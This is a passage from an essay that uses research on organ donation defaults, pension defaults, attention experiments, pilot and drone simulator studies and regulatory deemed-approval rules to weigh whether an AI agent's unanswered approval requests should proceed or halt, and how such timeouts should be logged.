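Decision Science News' *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2004) correctly described these figures as the proportion of the population in the donor pool. Others have misread them. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely saying that the chart shows the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs". Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, has complained repeatedly about this mistake and lists Daniel Kahneman among those who made it. In an opt-out country, the figure includes everyone who has not objected, whether they want to donate, have never thought about it or don't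 know the law exists.

Johnson and Goldstein estimated a much smaller difference in donations, with opt-out countries having about 16% more deceased donors after allowing for other differences between countries.

### What happened to donations

When comparing countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the law from everything else that affects transplants. Spain, the usual success story for presumed consent, also has trained transplant coordinators in its hospitals, who ask the family before going ahead. Following a single country through a change in its law avoids some of this problem.

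Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, compared deceased donation before and after the switch to an opt-out default in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They found neither a jump at the switch nor a lasting improvement in the trend afterward. The pandemic reduced donations toward the end of the period, and the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* notes that recovery was still slow in 2022. Dallacker concludes there that switching doesn't automatically raise donations without investment in health care and public information.

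Wales was the first part of the United Kingdom to adopt opt-out organ donation, under a law passed in 2013 that took effect in December 2015. Supporters hoped to copy Spain, but early assessments found no clear rise in transplants. England followed in May 2020, a few months into the pandemic, so its results are hard to interpret. They are not encouraging, though, because within a few years families were agreeing to donation less often than before the law changed.

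*Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* covers countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023, and counts both deceased donors and living donors, such as people who give a kidney. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, an increase small enough to be chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, which was statistically significant. In four further studies, people were less willing to make a living donation to a stranger under opt-out, apparently because they believed deceased donors were already meeting the need.

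A deceased donor can supply about three transplants, and a living donor usually supplies one. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the switch to opt-out added roughly 3.6 transplants per million people from deceased donors and removed 4.6 from living donors. The first figure is too uncertain to conclude that opt-out causes deaths, but a study of deceased donors alone would have missed the decline in living donation.

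*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of earlier studies, is more favorable to presumed consent, but it too treats the law as one influence among many, and recommends investing in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. Overall, the evidence is compatible with a modest benefit in countries that prepare well, but not with one close to the size of the gap between Denmark and Sweden on the donor chart.

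### What a family can learn from silence

A change in status has so little effect mainly because the status rarely decides whether a donation happens. In most countries doctors ask the relatives, whatever the register contains, and the relatives can usually prevent the donation. They want to know what the person would have wanted, and the default affects how much they can learn about that from the register.

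Suppose that 70 people in 100 are willing to donate their organs. Under opt-in, 40 of them register, so their families know they were willing. Of the other 60 people, 30 were willing and 30 weren't, so each of their families can only assume a 50% chance that their relative was willing. Now suppose the country switches to opt-out and 10 of the unwilling people object, which gives their families a clear no. Of the 90 who did nothing, 70 were willing, or 78%. A family that knew nothing about the register would have guessed 70%, so it learns very little from the fact that a relative never objected.

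In this invented example, 40 families could rely on a signature under opt-in and none can under opt-out, even though the official count of donors rises from 40 to 90. Real opt-out systems lose this information too. Wales and England reduce the problem by letting people register a yes as well as a no. But someone who believes the law already counts them as a donor has less reason to register or to discuss donation at home. A grieving family that isn't sure what the person wanted may then refuse because refusing feels safer.

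### Timeouts recorded as approvals

A log of an agent's actions can be wrong in the same way as the donor chart. In the earlier example of 100 requests, people answered 80 and approved 72, and under proceed-by-default the agent acted 92 times. If the log records all 92 actions as "approved", it overstates human approval by 20. In the version where everyone who would have said yes stops replying, the log still shows 92 approvals, though people gave none.

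This matters most when someone uses the log to decide how much to trust the agent. A manager who sees a 92% approval rate may conclude that reviewers checked the agent's work and found it sound, and may then shorten the timeout or remove some of the requests. As a result, fewer people answer, the recorded approval rate rises, and the agent seems more trustworthy. A halt-by-default system that records every timed-out request as "rejected" is also misleading, because a developer studying the refusals will find many harmless actions that nobody objected to.

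This is easy to fix. The log can record a person's yes, a person's no and a timeout as separate entries, along with the rule that applied. An investigator looking into the missing billing table would then know that nobody had agreed to the deletion. A family can't tell from a donor register after a switch to opt-out whether their relative agreed to donate or just never responded. Even with separate entries, a person may have approved a request without reading it.

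### Errors and repeated requests

People filling in a pension or donor form don't have to catch a hidden mistake, and that changes what makes a default good. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 82% of people agreed to be donors under opt-out and 79% agreed when asked directly, so opt-out seems to be a fair substitute for asking.

If people would approve 90 of every 100 requests an agent makes, that test strongly favors proceeding by default. Proceeding gets 10 requests wrong, while halting gets 90 wrong. But the reason for asking is to catch those 10, and proceeding by default lets all of them through, even though it matches most of people's choices. If one of them deletes a table that the billing job still needs, the harm can outweigh the time saved on the other 90.

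These records also contain no stream of requests. Auto-escalation is the closest case because it raises the same question every year. People became less passive with repetition, as acceptance of the default fell from 43% to 29% over three rounds. That decline is a poor guide to how someone will answer an agent's fortieth request of the afternoon. Each pension increase took another 1% of an employee's pay, which gave the employee a growing reason to object, and the increases came a year apart, whereas the agent's fortieth request may look just like the other 39.

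The pension records also contain only outcomes, not how people reached them. An employee who studied the plan and decided that 3% was right looks the same in the data as one who never opened the letter. This hardly matters for retirement saving, since both have the same amount in the account, but it matters a great deal for an approval request, because only someone who read the request could have noticed the billing job.

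## Laboratory experiments on defaults, attention and time limits

Researchers can learn more about how people reach a decision from laboratory experiments than from pension records, because in the laboratory they can time each choice, pay participants for correct ones and know in advance which defaults are wrong. They can also have the same person face a default many times in a row, as happens when an AI agent repeatedly requests approval.

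### How large the effect is, and how much it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in designs from laboratory and field studies, covering 73,675 people. Where the outcome was a yes or no, people ended up with an option 27 percentage points more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. Across all 58 comparisons, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations.

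Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in results, so the average effect is a poor guide to what would happen in a new setting such as an approval timeout.

To test the three explanations of the default effect, two trained raters judged how strongly each one applied to each study's design. Effects were larger where people could read the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In real systems, that effort does vary a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by checking a box and later required a notarized statement.

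Average effects can also be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this, but their method suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The dispute later widened to *nudges* in general, meaning small changes in how a choice is presented. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) cites three reviews from 2022 that found fairly modest effects. In one of them, Maier and colleagues argued that no evidence for an average effect remained after correcting for publication bias. These reviews cover many kinds of nudge, so they don't overturn the result for defaults, but they are a reason not to rely on the 27-point figure.

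### Learning to follow a default

An average over studies can't show how one person responds to meeting good defaults repeatedly. A user whose agent makes requests that are nearly always fine has this experience under proceed-by-default, because silence nearly always gives the right result. The user may learn to stop checking, and may not start again when the agent begins making mistakes.

De Haan and Linde (2018), in *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’*, ran the experiment that comes closest to this. In each round, participants chose among six options that paid different amounts. Each option had several attributes, and it was hard to work out which option was best. The default was always the best option for one group and a random one of the six for the other. After 25 rounds, the default became random for everyone.

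In the first phase, the group with good defaults correctly chose them almost every time. The other group also chose the default more often than the alternatives, though it was no better. According to NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a research news article from de Haan's university, participants quickly noticed when the defaults changed, and many stopped following them. But the group used to good defaults still followed the default more often than the other group did, and made worse choices as a result.

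De Haan's explanation is that people find an option more attractive once they have chosen it. Lost practice could also have contributed. People who accepted 25 correct answers had less reason to work through the task than people who had to find the answers alone, and people who are bad at the task have more reason to rely on the default. Laziness seems less likely, because *Nudge lullaby* (2011), an early version of the study, found that the gap in performance remained after controlling for a rough measure of effort. It also found a significant effect among men but not among women, though this doesn't establish that the effect differs between them.

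Twenty-five rounds were enough to create the habit, and a coding agent can send that many requests in a morning. It is not known whether 300 rounds would strengthen the habit. The experiment may understate the danger, because the change in the defaults was so easy to notice. A random default among six options is wrong five times in six, so anyone who checked two defaults had a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong.

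A decline in an agent's behavior is likely to be harder to notice. Suppose that an update raises its share of harmful requests from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, and that a user checks ten of the next hundred. The chance that all ten are harmless is 60%. The consequences of a bad approval can also be delayed. If the agent deletes a table that a monthly billing job needs, the user may keep trusting the agent for weeks. A company that installs a new model, or moves an agent from editing test files to migrating customer data, should therefore assume that its reviewers will keep reviewing requests as they did before.

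Halt-by-default may not avoid this problem. When most requests are fine, people don't learn to trust silence, because it usually gives the wrong result. But "yes" is usually the right answer, and if people come to prefer what they have chosen before, they would start approving requests without reading them. De Haan and Linde's experiment can't settle this, because the good option in its first phase was always the default.

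### Dropping out

People may also stop checking because they have worked out that it isn't worthwhile. Caplin and Martin (2012), in *Defaults and Attention*, call this "dropping out", which means accepting the default without looking at the alternatives.

In their example, a prize lies behind one of two options, with a 2/3 chance that it is the right-hand one. Someone who picks the right-hand option without looking wins 67% of the time. Looking can produce one or two clues, each correct three times in four. One clue raises the chance of winning to 75%, and two raise it to 81%. A little attention seldom produces a clue, so it is mostly wasted. People therefore do best by either looking properly or not looking, and when attention takes enough effort, they stop looking altogether.

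A good default generally lowers that threshold. If the right-hand option is now correct 90% of the time, even two clues in a row pointing left only bring the odds to even, so clues of this quality become worthless. A quick glance at a request from a reliable agent may be worthless in the same way. Clues can still matter if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. When a wrongful deletion does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a single clue is reason enough to stop the deletion.

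Caplin and Martin tested the idea using decision time as a measure of attention. More people dropped out when the default was informative than when it was random. Somewhat fewer dropped out when they had to make an active choice than when they were given a random default, although both designs gave them the same information. But many people dropped out under every design, including active choice. In the 2017 version of *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin report that dropping out can cancel all the benefit of a good default. They found moderate evidence that dropping out was a rational response to the effort of paying attention.

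This supports the earlier prediction that forcing an answer does little to make people read, although the effect is slightly larger than the model predicted. It also suggests having the harness log how long each request was on the screen before the user clicked, which is easy to measure. A user who approves a long script in two seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, but one who takes two minutes may just have been away from the screen.

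### What people do with the attention they save

People who ignore one decision can give more thought to another. This is the best argument for proceed-by-default, and Altmann and colleagues tested it with 840 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool.

The experiment had ten main rounds of 60 seconds, in which participants could switch freely between two tasks. One task paid 30 cents for finding the largest of five sums, with one answer already selected. The other was a memory game with ten pairs of cards, which paid 3 cents a pair. The preselected answer was right 20% of the time in one group and 80% of the time in another. A third group also had a default that was right 20% of the time, but each sum had two numbers to add instead of four.

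| Average per round | Poor default | Good default | Poor default, easier sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums task answered correctly | 73.6% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| Earnings from the memory game (cents) | 18.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Time spent on the sums (seconds) | 17.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Rounds in which people never looked at the sums | 15.8% | 22.4% | 8.4% |

With the good default, participants got more sums right while spending a quarter less time on them, and they used the time saved to earn 22% more from the memory game. Their total earnings rose from 41.0 to 49.2 cents a round, with about half of the increase coming from the memory game. The participants who were best at the sums gained almost entirely in the memory game, so measuring only the sums would have missed nearly all of their benefit.

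The same could be true of a developer whose agent doesn't interrupt them over every file edit. The experiment also matches the choice between two timeout rules fairly well. If 80 of every 100 requests are fine, leaving all 100 unanswered gives the right result 80 times under proceed-by-default and 20 times under halt-by-default. Altmann and colleagues compared defaults that were right at these same two rates.

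Every wrong answer in the experiment lost the same 30 cents, whereas mistakes in overseeing an agent can differ in severity. Wrongly keeping the default lets a harmful action through under proceed-by-default and blocks a useful one under halt-by-default. If every wrong answer in the experiment counts as a default wrongly kept, the good-default group let through 13 harmful actions per 100 rounds, and the poor-default group blocked 26 useful ones. If people behaved the same way with an agent, the good default's advantage, including the gains in the memory game, would disappear once letting a harmful action through was about three times as bad as blocking a useful one. This figure is rough because participants would probably have been more careful with more at stake, but it suggests using proceed-by-default for actions that are easy to undo, and not for actions such as deleting customer data.

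People also seem to have caught a smaller share of the wrong defaults when most defaults were right. If nobody abandoned a correct default, participants corrected 67% of the wrong ones in the poor-default group and 35% in the good-default group. But the 35% rises to 55% if people abandoned 5% of the correct defaults.

The easier sums produced about the same gains as the good default, and fewer people ignored the task. Making approval requests quicker to check should likewise free attention, and this doesn't depend on the agent being right.

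Participants learned from the instructions how often the default was correct, and that rate stayed the same over the ten rounds. Users of an agent have to estimate its error rate, which can change without their knowing. Altmann and colleagues therefore show what people do with their attention when they can safely rely on a default, but not whether they would notice if relying on it became unsafe.

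In *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers* (2019), Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch paid participants 40 cents to remember a number for 30 seconds and 10 cents to choose the largest of three sums during that time. One of the three answers, picked at random, was the default. When the number was easy to remember, participants ended up with the default 32% of the time, about as often as the default was correct. When the number was hard to remember, this rose to 60%, and in about a third of cases participants never looked at the sums.

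People made better choices in the sums when the default was removed and they had to answer, and also when the default stayed but the sums were shown on the screen throughout. Both changes made people worse at remembering the number, and those losses cancelled out the gains. Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023), in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)*, examined the published version, *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers* (2022), and found its results robust.

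An agent that insists on an answer may therefore get a better one but make its user's other work worse. That can be worthwhile for a request to delete a customer table, but not for one to rename a file. An agent that sends hundreds of requests will send many that are as minor as renaming a file.

### Very short deadlines

In the Agno example, a person has ten seconds to approve or reject the deletion of old records. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, studied what happens when people have even less time. Their four experiments had between 119 and 637 participants, and each participant decided once whether to give a ten-cent bonus to charity. In some experiments the donation was hypothetical. The default was to donate for half the participants and to keep the money for the other half. In three of the experiments, some people had two seconds to decide and others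 had as long as they liked.

The table gives the share who donated, pooled across these experiments and several related ones.

| Time to decide | Donating is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 33% | 45 |
| Longer or unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 |

A short deadline strengthened both defaults, raising donations when donating was the default and lowering them when it wasn't. By the same logic, a very short timeout would let more actions through under proceed-by-default and block more under halt-by-default, even with a user at the screen.

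Some of the larger gap probably comes from the $1 - r$ term, since the page moved on after two seconds whether or not people had answered. However, participants with two seconds did not report being less able to make the decision they wanted. The first experiment found a similar pattern without a deadline. People who took less than 1.6 seconds donated more when donating was the default, while those who took more than 3.9 seconds donated less. Quick and slow deciders may differ in other ways, but this hints that reviewers who rush through a long queue of requests could become more dependent on the default even without a timeout.

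The default's effect also depends on whether people know about the deadline. In the largest experiment, which used a nationally representative American sample, the two-second limit produced a gap of 65 points among people who hadn't heard about it and 46 points among those who had. White and colleagues suggest that knowing about the limit made people correct for the default's influence. White told the University of Illinois's news bureau, in Ciciora's *Nudges for default decisions influenced by time constraints, study says* (2021), that people caught off guard may select a default by mistake. An approval request should therefore show a countdown as well as the timeout rule.

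These results provide little evidence about a thirty-minute timeout. With unlimited time, the default made no significant difference in any of the four experiments, and two pilot studies with deadlines longer than two seconds found no significant effect either. A user who sees the request about the customer table at 6:01 has plenty of time, but one who first sees it at 6:29 is in a situation much closer to that of the participants. Since each participant made only one decision, with ten cents at stake, the experiments can't show how people respond to the fortieth countdown of the day.

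### Making people wait

A designer can also set a minimum time for a decision. In *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021) asked 202 students in Sydney to choose 12 times how much insurance to buy. Students started each choice with the equivalent of 20 Australian dollars and could lose 10 if an uninsured event occurred. One choice, drawn at random, counted for payment. The default was either no insurance or insurance against all four possible events.

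Students who could go at their own pace took 16 seconds on average. They insured against 2.07 events when the default was no insurance and 2.57 when it was full insurance. Other students had to stay on each screen for 45 seconds but could make and revise their choice at any point. They insured against 2.33 and 2.26 events under the same two defaults, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

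The wait only removed the benefit of hurrying. It didn't change which option people started with or what the default might seem to recommend. Ortmann and colleagues therefore take the result as direct evidence that people keep defaults partly to save mental effort, which Jachimowicz and colleagues had failed to detect with their ratings.

A harness could copy this by disabling the approve button for the first 45 seconds. With 100 requests a day, this would add 75 minutes of waiting, so it makes sense only for a few dangerous actions. The delay may also work less well outside the laboratory, because the students had no second task during the wait, whereas a developer has other windows open. In the experiments by Altmann and colleagues, people with a second paid task moved much of their attention to it.

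## Simulator experiments on consent and veto

Participants in these laboratory experiments chose between sums of money, insurance policies and small donations. The work of airline pilots and operators of unmanned aircraft is closer to that of an AI agent's user, because a machine proposes an action and they decide whether it happens. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared approval with veto in this setting since at least the 1990s. They call approval *management by consent* (the machine acts only if the operator agrees) and veto *management by exception* (the machine acts unless the operator objects).

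### Level 5 and level 6

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, drew up the ten-level scale that includes a veto window. At level 1 the human decides and does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. These are the levels closest to an approval request:

| Level | What the computer does | The same level for the customer table |
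|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The agent recommends the deletion, and the user runs the command |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The agent deletes the table after a yes |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The agent deletes the table at 6:30 unless the user says no |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The agent deletes the table and reports it |

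Consent is level 5 and exception is level 6. The scale doesn't specify what happens to a proposal that nobody answers, so level 5 covers both halt-by-default and wait-for-answer. The difference hardly matters for an operator who never leaves the controls.

Researchers don't all use "consent" and "exception" in the same way. In *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009) write that the operator selects the task under consent and the computer selects it under exception. Defined this way, the two modes differ in who takes the initiative as well as in what silence means, so two experiments with the same labels may have tested different things.

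### What pilots said they wanted

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) followed up the pair's earlier survey, in which 206 airline pilots compared management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. They were more open to management by exception when they were short of time, when they had a lot to do, or when the task wasn't critical.

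Low stakes are a good reason to accept a veto rule, and a much better one than the operator being busy. A busy operator finds approving actions more of a nuisance, but is also less likely to notice a bad action in time to stop it.

Stopping an automated system may also leave the user with more work. In the survey, 78% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many had found it too hard or too easy to override. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that over three-quarters of pilots' problems with overriding automation came from reprogramming the system, and the rest from taking over by hand. An agent's user can veto the deletion at 6:29 with one click, but then has to tell the agent how to finish a migration that was planned around deleting the old table.

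### Why pilots approved bad proposals

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control (clearances). Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

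The conflicts were of two kinds. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction was wrong. For example, a clearance might tell the crew to "descend" to an altitude above their current one, which a pilot could catch by comparing the two numbers. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction was fine but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot didn't expect. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they had expected.

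In Olson's example, a pilot enters a new landing runway and the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the approach, because it assumes the aircraft will now arrive from the other direction. If the new runway is just alongside the old one, air traffic control still expects the crew to observe those limits. Pilots often fail to notice that the limits are gone, because they check the instruments mainly to confirm that what they asked for has happened. This check can show them that a requested change is missing, but it gives them no reason to look where an unrequested change would appear.

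The same goes for a user who approves "move the customer data to the new database" and gets a script that also deletes the old table. Checking that the data has arrived won't reveal the deletion.

In a simulator study that Olson cites from his own dissertation, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A harness that counts a request as reviewed once the user opens its details would not detect this kind of failure.

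Olson also found that pilots knew less about the state of the aircraft when a system loaded clearances into the flight computer for them. They were less likely to catch the impossible "descent", and when the aircraft began to climb, some responded late or started troubleshooting the autopilot. Entering the numbers by hand had presumably made pilots take them in. This qualifies the earlier prediction that making approval take more effort won't help much. Unlike an extra click, having to type the name of the table might make users think about which table it is, though not once they start pasting it in.

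In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, as one would expect, but so was low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well. Telling users to be suspicious of an agent may not help if they don't know what to check.

More experience didn't consistently help either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the data-link system's mistakes. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their training and hadn't yet learned enough from flying to replace it. He also warns that having a second crew member confirm each entry catches relatively few errors, because both people understand the situation in much the same way. Two developers who approve the same migration plan from the same summary could easily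 miss the same problem too.

Every descent contained a conflict, so these pilots met far more conflicts than they would in ordinary flying, and by the eighth descent they had good reason to expect one. Detection is probably worse in routine work. The experiment tested only consent, so it doesn't show whether the pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts with a veto.

### One operator, several aircraft

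Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) did compare the two rules, along with manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets. Some had a decision aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 95% of the time. Nobody told them which aid they had, so their situation was closer to that of an agent's user than in Altmann's experiments, where participants knew how often the default was correct.

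According to Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and exception, and gave operators the best awareness of the situation. Ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid as well as on the rule, so the study doesn't establish which rule people found easier or trusted more overall. Cummings and Mitchell note that when Ruff and other colleagues studied the question again in 2004, they found no difference between the rules.

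Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment had a veto window much like an approval timeout. Twelve people, recruited for their military, piloting or drone experience, each supervised four aircraft on a simulated bombing mission, using one of four designs. In the veto design, the system armed and fired the weapons itself, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each of these actions and let the operator stop it. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could destroy something that was no longer a target.

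Operators with the veto design scored highest on questions about the current situation, perhaps because they had less to do and more time to watch. But they destroyed more wrong targets than operators using two of the other designs. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of *automation bias*, in which people accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. There were eight wrongful strikes, only three people used each design, and the differences between designs were not statistically significant. People with the manual design had to fire every weapon themselves, so automation bias can't explain their errors, yet they made more of them than people with the two designs in between. Workload had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight strikes happened in the busier of the two sessions.

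Cummings and Mitchell also say that management by consent produced the worst performance in their experiment, but the design they mean is at level 4. The computer highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested how to relieve them, while operators still armed and fired the weapons. Operators' scores fell in the busier session largely because they kept asking for later deadlines to prevent problems that might never arise. The result is useful evidence about distracting displays but weak evidence about approval requests.

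*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared consent with exception among pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background, all operating an unmanned aircraft simulator. It found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness, though a single thesis experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The direct comparisons therefore offer only a little support for consent.

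### How workload and reliability change the result

An invented example helps explain why the results vary. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 10 of them faulty. The operator spots half of the faults in the proposals they examine and never rejects a sound one. When the operator is busy, some proposals go unexamined. Those proposals don't go ahead in time under consent, but they do under exception.

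| Proposals the operator gets to | Rule | Faulty actions carried out | Sound actions held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Consent | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | Exception | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | Consent | 4 | 18 |
| 80 | Exception | 6 | 0 |
| 40 | Consent | 2 | 54 |
| 40 | Exception | 8 | 0 |

If the operator has time to review every proposal, the rules give the same result, so an experiment with a light workload may well find no difference. As the workload grows, exception lets more faulty actions through and consent holds up more sound ones. Which rule is better depends on how the experimenter scores these two outcomes. In both of the busier cases, exception lets through nine extra sound actions for each extra faulty one, so it is better unless a faulty action does more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. This threshold rises with the system's reliability, and would be 99 if only one proposal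 in 100 were faulty.

The example keeps the operator's detection rate fixed, but workload and the software's reliability can change it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes US Air Force Research Laboratory experiments in which participants assigned tasks to several unmanned aircraft and chose their routes. When the software did most of the work, participants became complacent, and after a run of good routes they could miss a bad one. When they did more of the work themselves, the software's reliability made less difference. This resembles what de Haan and Linde found with defaults that stopped being good, except that these operators had flight displays to check.

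More automation didn't always save time, either. In another of these experiments, participants took longer on routing when automation was high because they were checking suggestions from an aid they couldn't fully rely on. If a user has to work out for themselves whether a migration plan is sound, reviewing it could take nearly as long as writing it.

Under management by exception, operators need to act only when something is wrong, but they still have to follow what the machines are doing to notice it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimated how many aircraft one person could manage. Even under management by exception, the estimate fell by 36% after allowing for the delays that occur when operators lose track of the situation.

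Operators also have to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to fix the problem. The user with the customer table is in a similar position. At 6:05 they have no particular reason to think anything still depends on the table, and by the time the billing job fails, the veto window has long since closed.

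One response is to change the level of automation as conditions change. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did better when the software took on more of an image-analysis task after their performance dropped than when the level of automation stayed fixed. But in a later experiment with 24 people, a group whose automation changed on a timetable, regardless of how they were doing, performed about as well, possibly because the change itself kept people alert.

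Mixing levels of automation can also confuse people. Participants were faster at two linked tasks when both had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attributed some of the difficulty to people misremembering which setting was active. Those levels weren't simply consent and veto, but a team that sets some of its agent's requests to proceed on timeout and others to halt could have the same problem.

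When participants could choose the setting, highly extraverted people tended to pick the one that required a response only to veto an action, while less extraverted people picked the one that required their consent. If users choose their own timeout rule, their choice may therefore reflect their personality more than the risk of the action.

### Operators who are always there

The participants in these experiments were at the controls throughout. Cummings and Mitchell trained theirs for 90 to 120 minutes, tested them in two half-hour sessions and offered $50 to the best performer. The user of an AI agent has other work to do, may have had no training, and may keep approving requests for months. A half-hour session is long enough to overload someone, but too short to show how a quiet month of good proposals affects their attention.

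The simulators compare the rules only while someone is there to answer, which is when they differ least.

The proposals were also easier to judge than many of an agent's. A pilot can check an altitude against an instrument, and a drone operator can check a target against a list. Whether the customer table is safe to delete may depend on code that another team wrote, so a mistake there is more like the implementation conflicts that pilots were worst at detecting. However, a pilot has to decide while the aircraft is descending, while a user under wait-for-answer can take as long as they need to search for anything that still reads from the table.

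## Public agencies and hospitals that put a clock on reviewers

Unlike the operators in these simulators, government officials spend years reviewing applications, and sometimes a deadline passes before they have decided. The law often sets the outcome in advance, as a timeout rule does for an AI agent's request. Hospitals have similar rules for treatments that no doctor has renewed. Both settings can show how people reorganize their work once they know what will happen if they run out of time.

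### Thirty days to stop a clinical trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, and the trial can begin, unless the agency has imposed a *clinical hold*, an order that blocks it. Trials therefore proceed by default after a 30-day veto window, even though a bad decision can kill people.

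The company must also follow the regulations on informed consent and ethics review, so the FDA's silence is enough only if a separate committee has approved the trial. A team could copy this by letting the agent delete the customer table at 6:30 only if a separate check has confirmed that no program still reads from it.

A veto also has to take effect quickly. When the FDA revised its rules in 1987, some commenters wanted companies to be able to talk to the responsible official before a hold took effect. One wanted holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA explained in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that it had designed holds for reviewers who have little time to decide whether a study should begin. If a hold had to wait for an appeal, the trial could start in the meantime.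 The FDA can also stop a trial that is already running, whereas a user cannot reverse the deletion of a table.

When researchers test emergency treatments on patients who are in no condition to consent, silence from the FDA means no. According to CustomsMobile (2025), a website that reproduces federal regulations, a company needs the agency's written authorization before starting a trial with an exception from informed consent. The agency still has 30 days to answer, but the trial can't begin without an answer. The same reviewers therefore work under both rules, and the kind of trial, not their workload, determines which one applies.

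### Permits granted by silence

The European Union has a similar rule for many of the permits that businesses need to offer services. Under Article 13(4) of its Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC*, 2006), if an authority doesn't respond in time, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted." This is called *tacit authorization* or *deemed approval*. Governments may choose a different rule where the public interest, including the interests of other people affected, justifies it. The directive also requires authorities to acknowledge each application, state the deadline and, where it applies, warn that silence will count as approval.

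The Netherlands wrote general rules for deemed approval into its administrative law in 2009. *Remedies Against Administrative Silence in the Netherlands* (de Graaf, Hoogstra and Marseille, 2020) explains that an authority has eight weeks to decide unless another law sets a different period. A tacit permit normally takes effect on the third day after the deadline, in case the authority mailed a decision on the last day. After the deadline, the authority can no longer issue a valid refusal. But for six weeks after announcing the permit, the authority can withdraw it or add conditions if necessary to prevent serious harm to the public interest. It must then compensate the permit holder for the resulting damage.

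Environmental permits, which include building permits, had a stronger safeguard. The applicant couldn't use a tacit permit until the period for objections had ended. A harness could do something similar by making the customer table inaccessible at 6:30 and waiting a week to erase it. The billing job would then fail while someone could still restore the data.

The Dutch government also left many permits out of the scheme. According to an official evaluation, *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb* (Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues, 2013), these included permits under the laws on nuclear energy, mining and space activities, and permits for private security firms. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, raised the more basic objection that the less harm a tacit permit can do, the less reason there is to require a permit at all. The government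 largely accepted this and preferred, where possible, to replace permits with general rules, sometimes combined with a duty to notify the authority.

That objection applies to approval timeouts too. If a team doesn't mind its agent renaming files when nobody answers, it could drop the request and have the agent report what it did. Proceeding by default makes sense for a narrower set of actions, where a person might know of a reason to object but the team can accept the result if nobody does.

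### Whether deemed approval speeds up decisions

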